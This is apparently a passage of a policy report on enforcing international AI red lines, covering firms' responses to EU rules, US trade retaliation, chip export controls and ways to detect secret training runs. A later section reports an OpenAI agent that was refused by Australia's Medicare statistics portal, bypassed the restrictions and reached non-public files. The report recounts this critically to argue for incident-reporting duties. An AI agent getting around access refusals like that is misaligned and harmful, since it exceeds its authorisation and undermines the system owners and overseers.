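A separate European version is good enough for a ban on social scoring but does little about a weakest-link risk. If a model can help people make biological weapons, its developer could filter the European version and sell the unfiltered one elsewhere. If regulators required the developer to remove the knowledge from the model, a separate version would be much more expensive, and the firm would have a stronger reason to comply everywhere. A ban on self-improving systems could be expensive enough to make the firm leave the market.

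Breaking the rule can be cheaper than complying, adapting or leaving. Suppose a separate version of the product costs 8 and the fine is 30. If the firm has a one-in-five chance of paying the fine, the expected cost of breaking the rule is 6, less than the cost of the separate version. If the chance is one in two, the expected cost is 15, and the firm does better to comply.

### Grok and the ban on undressing software

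Shortly before Christmas 2025, Elon Musk's social network X added an "edit image" button to Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Users could edit any picture on the platform, and some used the button to undress people, as Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026).

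Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day. The Philippines followed within a week. In mid-January, X said that the Grok account on its platform would stop editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, wherever the user was. X also said it would stop users from generating such images from scratch in countries where they are illegal. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access before the end of January, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises. Journalists who tested Grok afterwards could still sometimes get it to produce sexualised images of people who had not consented.

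The three blocks alone probably do not explain the worldwide change. Before X announced it, regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations, and American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores. The regional change is easier to attribute to law, since X tied it to what each country prohibits. But if X blocks users by location, someone in a country without a ban can still make a sexual image of a person in Jakarta.

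The EU responded with a ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes, which has applied since 2 December 2026. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce it, and people can complain to them or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep undressing apps off their services. Starting with these companies is practical because a small foreign operator may have no office or assets in Europe. The news site 444 cites research that mapped 181 undressing websites and found that they attracted more than 40 million visitors a month on average. It is too early to know how many of these sites will comply, block Europeans or ignore the ban, and the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January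 2027.

Europe may have needed enforcement more than a new ban. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service. X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". The Commission began investigating in January but had not decided by early December. In the invented example, a delay like this lowers the chance of a fine and makes breaking the rule more attractive.

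### Withdrawals, delays and partial promises

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. These changes were mostly regional. In the same week, OpenAI also let users worldwide keep their conversations out of training, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

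In January 2025, the same authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, and on 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. This regional withdrawal was incomplete because Italians could still download DeepSeek's open-weight model.

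DeepSeek was more accommodating when Italy's competition authority complained that it did not warn users clearly enough about false answers. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised better warnings. Adding a warning costs little, but satisfying the privacy regulator might have required DeepSeek to change how it stores and uses data. The difference fits the cost comparison in the example, though DeepSeek may simply have learned to deal with European regulators.

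American companies have more often delayed products than left a market. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies. It brought them to European iPhones at the end of March 2025, about five months after their American release. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-interpreting models from companies and individuals based in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. But Apple also needed time to add languages, and companies that want weaker rules have a reason to blame them for delays. The rules concerned competition and privacy, so these cases are only indirect evidence about red lines.

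In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help providers of general-purpose AI meet their duties under the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the firms that signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, but it stayed in the European market and still has to comply with the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

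Under the safety chapter, a developer should write down how it will assess and limit a model's most serious risks. A developer would normally use one plan for a model everywhere it sells access, so the effect is worldwide. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, several of the signatories had already promised to publish similar plans. The code did not prompt those promises, though it may have made them more detailed and harder to abandon.

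### When the home government intervenes

Some companies stay, comply in part and fight the rule with their government's help. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the Digital Services Act, including misleading users with its blue checkmarks. President Trump called the fine censorship. Weeks later the State Department imposed visa bans on five people, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

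X appealed against the fine in February 2026 but also changed its service. In July the Commission accepted X's plan, which included giving researchers more data. Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports that on 24 September the US Justice Department asked to join the case on X's side, arguing that the Commission was trying to regulate companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". X's European headquarters are in Ireland, so the argument looks weak in this case. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports that the Commission told reporters it would defend the fine. Gulf News' September account of the visa bans does not mention Washington lifting any of them.

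The largest threat followed a competition case. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and the next day Trump promised a trade investigation and a "substantial TARIFF". Mason notes in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that a new investigation would take months, but that Trump could revive an old one into European digital services taxes. By early December there was no public sign that his officials had formally opened the new investigation.

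In November the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 15% on the EU and similar measures against 13 other economies. According to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026), these concern excess manufacturing capacity, not technology rules. But the proposal also includes a 20% rate that Washington could impose on the EU if it found talks or existing commitments unsatisfactory. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

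American officials have a serious argument as well as threats, because a rule that applies only above a very high threshold can burden large foreign companies while sparing local competitors. The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026) reports that David Sacks, then a White House official, compared Europe's rules to a tariff on American companies. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, had already set out how Washington could retaliate if talks on the Digital Markets Act failed. A red line that applied equally to every developer would be less open to the charge of discrimination, though American companies might still bear most of the burden because they have most of the frontier models.

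The pressure extends to other middle powers. In April 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea and Australia as well as the EU, according to The Korea Times (2026). Canada had already given way on a related issue, dropping its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU is still considering such a tax, and the State Department told Politico in November 2026 that it opposed the idea.

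Such threats can make waiting more attractive than complying. In the second situation in the table, complying worldwide leaves the firm with 10. If the firm thinks its government has a 60% chance of getting the rule withdrawn, waiting is worth 15 before fines (60% of 25), so it beats complying if the firm expects to pay less than 5 in fines meanwhile. Pressure from the home government can therefore reduce compliance even if the foreign regulator never gives in.

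### A shipping rule and a tax rule

A government may try to stop an international rule before it takes effect, as the United States did with a charge on shipping emissions. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, approved a framework that would charge ships whose fuel exceeds emission limits. It would raise $10 billion to $15 billion a year, mostly to support cleaner fuels. Governments still had to adopt it formally at a meeting in October. Before that meeting, two American cabinet secretaries threatened sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions against states that backed the framework, and sanctions against individual officials, according to *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* in The Maritime Executive. On 17 October, governments voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year.

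In December 2026 they postponed the decision again. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries still supported the core design. But the talks produced only a three-page outline, which the IMO's secretary-general described as "not agreed text". According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline would drop one of the two sets of emission targets, at least at first. It would also let shipping companies invest in green projects, possibly for profit, instead of paying into a common fund. Ships would not have to comply before 2030. Negotiators will meet again in April and October 2027.

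American threats were one obstacle to the framework, but Saudi Arabia, other oil exporters and some states with large shipping registries had their own reasons to oppose it. Before the October vote, Cyprus, Greece and Malta threatened to break with the rest of the EU (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO*, 2026). Trump claims credit for stopping the framework, but nobody can tell how many of the 57 votes he changed.

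The United States had a good reason to attack the framework instead of just staying outside it, because foreign ports could still have applied it to American ships. A market-access condition on AI gives a state that stays outside the agreement the same reason to block the condition before it takes effect.

In taxation, the United States won an exemption for its multinationals. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. If a company's home country charged less, other countries could collect the difference. Trump rejected the agreement in January 2025, and Congress drafted a tax on investors from countries that applied the agreement to American companies. In June the other G7 members accepted an exemption for American multinationals, and Congress dropped the proposed tax. The wider group of countries approved the exemption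 in January 2026. It covers financial years from 2026, although each country has to put it into its own law. American multinationals still have to pay any minimum tax that a country charges on profits made there.

The countries justified the exemption by pointing to the minimum taxes that the United States already had. In effect, they certified the US system under threat, and by different standards from those they applied to everyone else. An AI coalition could face a similar demand to accept the White House's voluntary accord with six technology companies as equivalent to a treaty. If it agreed, the most important developers would keep their access to the coalition's markets without any enforceable red line at home.

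### Could a coalition withstand the pressure?

Members could share the losses from retaliation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule is worth 6 to each of ten members and a foreign government can impose a loss of 10 on any one of them. A member that bore this loss alone would give way. If all ten shared it equally, each would lose 1 and still be 5 better off with the rule. Sharing fails if the foreign government can impose a loss of more than 6 on every member at once. The tariffs proposed against 14 economies suggest that the United States is prepared to put pressure on many partners together, but American importers and consumers would pay part of such broad tariffs.

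A coalition can also threaten to retaliate. A law in force since December 2023 lets the EU answer economic coercion with tariffs or limits on services and investment. Bernd Lange, chair of the European Parliament's trade committee, called for quick action if Washington broke its tariff commitments and said the EU had the legal means, according to Yeni Şafak's *AB'den ABD'ye tarife resti*. But using the law would require support from a majority of member states, and those that sell most to the United States have the most to lose.

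Speed also matters, because a delay can help either side. The US Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, and the trade law he now relies on requires an investigation before he can impose new ones, which gives partners some months to agree on a response. In the case of the shipping framework, supporters agreed on a text in April, which left opponents six months to pressure them before the final vote. A treaty that took effect automatically once enough states had joined would avoid a second vote, though each government would still have to ratify it under pressure.

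Having other suppliers would also help. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office listed European companies that had enjoyed access to the American market and threatened restrictions on foreign services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the list included Mistral AI, the French developer that would be an obvious replacement for American models. A coalition that planned to rely on Mistral after an American withdrawal would have to consider whether Mistral could survive losing its American customers.

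Threats have not stopped the EU from enforcing its rules. It fined Google seven months after the visa bans, and its ban on software that digitally undresses people took effect during the tariff dispute. But few politicians want to defend software that does this to children. A ban on self-improving AI could bring much heavier retaliation, because the American government regards the technology as a source of national power.

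### What users lose when a firm leaves

ChatGPT was blocked in Italy for a month in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet restrictions rose. Users seem to have adapted quickly, partly by evading the block, but few companies had built their work around a chatbot by then. A hospital or software company that now uses one model throughout its operations would find it much harder to switch.

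Substitutes can also be less safe, for example if someone who loses a commercial chatbot turns to an open-weight model. And a firm that has left the market no longer has to report incidents to regulators or give them access for tests.

How much loss is acceptable when a firm leaves depends on what its departure prevents. If a maker of software that creates fake nude images of real people leaves Europe, its customers there lose a product they had no right to use, and fewer people become victims. But if a developer leaves because it refuses to stop work on a self-improving system, Europeans lose its other products and the system could still harm them.

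## Can control of AI chips hold back a state that stays outside?

A company that has left a market, or never sold anything, still needs chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. States that control the supply can therefore hinder a military programme or a laboratory with no customers, whereas market-access conditions cannot. They can also act before a dangerous system exists, which is one reason Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer limits on computing power to tests of finished models. Such tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

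Withholding chips mainly helps enforce red lines that a developer would cross by training a very large model or running many copies of one. It matters much less for a red line such as one against social scoring, because a government can run a scoring scheme on ordinary computers. Withholding chips also affects hospitals and universities in the hold-out state, which lose access to the same chips as the AI developer.

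### Who controls each step?

An American company, usually Nvidia, designs the processor. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures it with lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon using extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to avoid idle time.

| Step | Main companies and their share | Government with direct control |
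|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia: more than half of the world's AI computing power | United States |
| Manufacturing | TSMC: almost all advanced AI processors, and about 70% of all contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML: 100% | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix: more than half of sales in 2025; Samsung and Micron: nearly all the rest | South Korea for SK Hynix and Samsung, the United States for Micron |

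The United States also claims authority over many products from the other three places. Its foreign direct product rule applies American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or factory equipment. The rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip, because TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all use American machines. The United States used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and in December 2024 to stop Korean companies from selling high-bandwidth memory to China.

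ASML depends on the United States for hardware. Its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes the light source for its most advanced machines, so the US government could cut off a part that ASML could not quickly replace. The Dutch government has its own export licensing system. The United States has lobbied it heavily, and it has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

### The United States and its allies against China

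The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has also restricted sales of the machines used to make them, together with the Netherlands and Japan. The controls were meant to keep China behind, not to enforce a red line, but their results show what a coalition could achieve against a large hold-out.

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. In total computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

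Memory is the main bottleneck. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips rely on foreign high-bandwidth memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and half use a slower kind of memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's chip output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Many of its earlier processors were also made abroad. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

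SemiAnalysis, a research firm, is less pessimistic about China's ability to make processors. It estimates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity for them. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, since processors are of little use without memory. But it means Huawei's output could rise quickly if Chinese companies solved the memory problem.

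Even a small share of Nvidia's output is a lot of computing power. If a tenth of Huawei's 2026 chips worked together at full rated speed, they would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 32 hours. Real training runs reach perhaps a third of the rated speed, so a run of that size would take about four days. The MIRI draft would ban runs a tenth as large. Export controls have kept China well behind the United States, but China could still far exceed a fixed limit of this kind.

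Nobody knows how many finished chips smugglers have brought into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated the number for 2024 at about 140,000, but thought it could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Some of the newest chips get through. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions that Nvidia's B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

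Prices suggest that smugglers supply far fewer chips than buyers want. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. China's own import limits contributed to the shortage.

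### Licensed sales that Beijing limited

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is two generations behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers. McGuire warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists three conditions on the licences: a cap on exports at 50% of the quantity shipped to American customers, independent testing in the United States, and a 25% tariff on chips passing through the country.

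Beijing then held back most of the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries came in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. CNA reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Releasing the stockpile would add about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026.

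On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200's product family to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in one quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing weaker American chips to negotiate for better ones. That explanation looks less convincing now that Beijing has been offered better chips and still limits imports of them. Beijing seems willing to accept a shortage today to build up its own industry. A red-line coalition's threat to stop selling chips could therefore have less effect on China than its companies' demand would suggest.

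### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can also use chips that it cannot import by renting them in a foreign data centre. The US Commerce Department used to advise that export law did not cover providing computing power as a service. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way (BIS 2026).

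Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give companies based in China, or another country under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the owner starts renting them to such companies.

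The limit is far too high to enforce a red line like the one in the MIRI draft. At full rated speed, 750 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days. A company could also rent just under the limit at each of several unlinked data centres.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, so it is too early to say how many will comply. Enforcing the rule also depends on knowing who is using the chips, which exporters cannot tell from shipping records.

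### Pax Silica

Some states already cooperate on the supply chain. The United States launched Pax Silica, its group on AI supply chains, in December 2025. On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which control two of the steps in the table, did not sign.

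In the declaration, as published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories promise to protect technology and infrastructure for economic and national security, a purpose unrelated to red lines. They plan five working groups, on pro-innovation policies, AI adoption, supply chains, secure supply hubs, and security and resilience.

Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that the declaration defines sensitive technologies by the military, intelligence or economic advantage that "hostile actors" could gain from them. Under that definition, members would withhold chips from a state because it is hostile, regardless of what it is building. If an American company built a self-improving system, the declaration would give members a reason to protect the technology from theft, but not to stop the company.

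The group also shows how unequal such cooperation can be. On the day of the signing, Washington released its remote-access rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, one of the signatories. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers, and makes it harder for Israeli chip designers to get their chips made. These partners may hesitate to help enforce an agreement if they expect Washington to restrict them as well.

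China objected to the Pax Silica declaration as an exclusive grouping. VOA reports that the State Department had said it was not meant to isolate any country. A red-line coalition could use the same contacts between governments, but it would need to promise China access to chips in return for restraint, which Pax Silica does not do.

### The United States and China against everyone else

If China joined the coalition, outsiders could no longer turn to the only other country with a large AI chip industry of its own. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would make it virtually impossible for an outside country to produce the most advanced AI hardware. The allies are essential because neither the United States nor China makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines or most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

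Washington and Beijing might agree to keep AI chips from a state outside the agreement more easily than they would agree to limits on themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium and argues that countries share an interest in keeping the chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states. But Washington and Beijing might agree to deny chips to North Korea and still disagree about a rich hold-out that is a good customer or a military partner of one of them.

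A state that stays outside an agreement can build up a large stock of chips before the agreement takes effect. The United States planned to sell 35,000 advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates in 2025. According to McGuire, those chips had half the total processing power of all the AI chips that Huawei produced in China that year. To hold back such a state, a coalition would have to limit sales early, while the state was still a lawful buyer and perhaps before anyone knew whether it would join.

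### Middle powers against the United States

Middle powers could use chips against the United States by redirecting supplies to China, which is the threat in Forethought's plan, or by simply refusing to supply American companies. American law affects these two options differently.

American export law is a strong obstacle to redirecting supplies. Washington could declare the sales illegal and cut off what the seller needs to keep operating. ASML would lose its light sources, and Korean and Taiwanese factories would lose spare parts, software and maintenance for their American machines. Forethought concedes that the threat is currently far outside what politicians would consider.

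The United States has much less legal power to make foreign companies sell to it. Its export law can forbid a Dutch company to supply China but cannot make that company supply an American factory. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could require export licences for sales to the United States and then refuse them. The United States could still retaliate in the same ways, and Taiwan and South Korea also depend on US forces for protection.

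A refusal would also work slowly. American data centres would keep the chips they already had, which provide most of the world's AI computing power. TSMC makes some of Nvidia's processors in Arizona, with machines that ASML has already delivered, though the factory still needs foreign parts and servicing. Middle powers could seriously slow the growth of American computing power but could not halt a project that already had enough chips. Forethought suggests that they eventually demand the ability to disable American data centres, including chips they had already supplied. Washington would have to agree while it still needed their supplies.

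### How long would this leverage last?

Control of chips weakens over time because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, states outside the agreement can keep using the chips they have, and cutting off their supply gives them a reason to develop substitutes.

The MIRI team replies that chips break down and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock shrinks if it cannot buy more. The stock does shrink, but probably too slowly to offset better algorithms. Suppose an outsider has 10,000 chips and loses a tenth of them each year, leaving about 6,600 after four years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given model by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the remaining chips could do what would have taken about 530,000 at the start. Even if half the chips failed each year, those left after four years could do five times as much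 as the original stock.

Obsolescence makes little difference here. An old chip uses more electricity than a new one for the same work, which matters to a company competing on price. But a government trying to build a dangerous system may not care about the electricity bill, and the chip still performs as many operations as when it was new.

The calculation may exaggerate the danger, because it assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate and that the hold-out gets the improvements. Progress would probably be slower if the coalition stopped its own research and kept its results secret.

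The team's other reply, that substitutes take years, has better support. Epoch AI expects that China won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then. If China needs that long, a smaller country starting from nothing would need much longer.

But Chinese chips are starting to replace Nvidia's. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that by 2025 Nvidia's share of AI processor cards shipped in China was 55%, and Chinese companies had 41%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures computing power and the other counts cards, but the change is large. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable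 high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028.

A coalition could respond to better algorithms by lowering its limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing so whenever a new model matches an earlier one's performance with less computing power. Parties would have to obey the lower limit, but the coalition would have to stop ever smaller shipments to hold back outsiders. At the rate in the example, work that takes about 1,300 chips today would take 16 in four years, so customs officers would have to look for shipments as small as two servers.

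## How would a breach be detected, judged and penalised?

Suppose a red-line treaty sets the same limits as the MIRI draft, and a company in a state that has ratified it secretly starts a banned training run on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At a third of their rated speed, the chips pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations after a week and reach 10²⁵ after ten weeks. Someone has to notice the run, an authority has to find that it breaks the treaty, and a penalty has to follow. The company will have its model if these steps take more than ten weeks.

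### Finding a secret training run

Detection could start with a register of chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would have 120 days to list every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and would update the list every 90 days. A ten-week training run could begin and end between two updates, so the register alone would not reveal it. The register becomes useful when officials compare it with sales records. If chipmakers sold 60,000 chips to buyers in a country whose register lists 55,000, 5,000 are missing from the register.

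*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A developer can spread a training run over many small sites, but it still has to get the chips from a few makers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a secret site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be difficult to find. A site with 5,000 would draw about 7 megawatts, no more than many factories.

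Inspectors can visit a registered site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Governments could start doing this now if the host country lets the inspectors in. But a count would confirm only that the chips are there, not how they are used.

Inspectors need workload checks to learn what the chips are doing. The owner declares what each chip worked on, and the inspectors rerun samples of that work on computers that both sides trust. Over ten weeks, 5,000 chips provide 8.4 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 840,000 of them. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 90% of the hours to rule out a banned run. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same run would take 0.5% of the hours, so a company with a large lawful business could hide it much more easily.

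Most of these checks aren't ready. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways of checking compliance, three that rely on technology in or beside the chips and three that rely on people. They expect that cheats could evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler physical limit, which would allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

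Model evaluations test what a finished system can do, such as whether it helps people make biological weapons. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but testing a closed one requires the developer's cooperation and proof that the tested model is the one the company really uses. Some chips can run a test without showing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, though Baker and colleagues think skilled attackers could probably defeat the current versions. An evaluation also cannot reveal a model the company never declared.

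People inside the project may be the best source. The MIRI draft would void contracts that forbid them to report a breach, and would offer them and their families asylum. If each person who knows about the run has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is about 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Intelligence agencies can also recruit sources or intercept messages, but they often cannot show other governments the evidence without exposing how they got it.

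| Method | Does it work without the suspect state's consent? | Is it ready? | Red lines it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Partly, through foreign suppliers' sales records | The records exist, but no international register does | Limits on training |
| Inspection of data centres | No | Yes | Limits on training |
| Workload checks | No | Mostly not | Limits on training and on large-scale use |
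| Model evaluations | Only for models that outsiders can obtain or use | Yes, but the tests are immature | Help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if they can reach safety | Yes | Almost any, if enough people know |
| National intelligence | Yes | Yes | Large sites and secret state projects |

A company that cheats will choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90% of banned runs on registered chips but only 40% of those on hidden chips, the company will use hidden chips, and the chance of detection is 40%. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a system of checks by its weakest part.

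False alarms are a problem too. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in each party's territory. If a country had 500 monitored sites and routine checks wrongly flagged 1% of them each quarter, false alarms alone would use up all 20.

### Red lines that leave less evidence

A large training run is relatively easy to detect because it needs thousands of chips for weeks. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to activity on that scale. Someone who asks a model how to make a pathogen uses a few chips for a few minutes, and only the company running the model has a record of the conversation. If the person runs a downloaded open-weight model, nobody else has a record. A stolen or copied model is equally hard to trace because it fits on a portable drive.

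To detect breaches of these red lines, governments have to rely mainly on evaluations before release, developers' own monitoring and whistleblowers. National laws offer few examples to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that about half of the prohibitions on particular uses name a way of detecting a breach, but only a few of the jurisdictions prohibit anything in the areas where a breach could do the most damage.

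### What the Medicare case shows about reporting

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent on research into public spending on medicine. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the restrictions and reached "both public and non-public files", as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The portal held aggregated figures rather than patients' histories, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that patient records were accessed.

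TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal. | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the intrusion while reviewing its models' misbehaviour. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, tells the national cyber agency. | 89 |
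| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach. | 98 |

Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). Emails and texts later showed delays in Canberra as well (Information Age, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

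The case supports a duty to report incidents. If OpenAI had been obliged to tell Australia within 72 hours of discovering the intrusion, officials would have known by 14 August, almost four weeks earlier than they did but still 57 days after the intrusion. A reporting deadline does not shorten the time before discovery, so a treaty would also have to require developers to monitor their agents during tests and keep records. It should also name an office in each country to receive reports, since an email to a general mailbox can sit there for days.

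A reporting duty has to cover more than breaches of the red lines. The IDAIS scientists' red line on cyberattacks applies to attacks that cause serious losses, and this intrusion apparently caused none. Other governments would still want to know that an agent had ignored a refusal, because another agent might do so in a hospital or a power station.

The duty to report nuclear accidents is a precedent for an AI treaty. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By September, states had adopted a convention requiring governments to notify countries that an accident might affect, and the convention took effect the following month. A similar duty may be one of the easier parts of an AI treaty to agree on after a shock. However, if the United States stayed outside the treaty, Australia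 would still depend on its own law and on OpenAI's willingness to inform it.

### Who decides that a party has broken the treaty?

Suppose an engineer reports the secret training run on day 20. Under the MIRI draft, a worried party can demand an explanation from the accused government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could arrive on about day 26, by which time the company would have carried out nearly four times the permitted number of operations.

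This timetable assumes that the council agrees at once, but its two initial members, the United States and China, could each block an inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and the accused state cannot vote. The nuclear test-ban treaty would require 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection.

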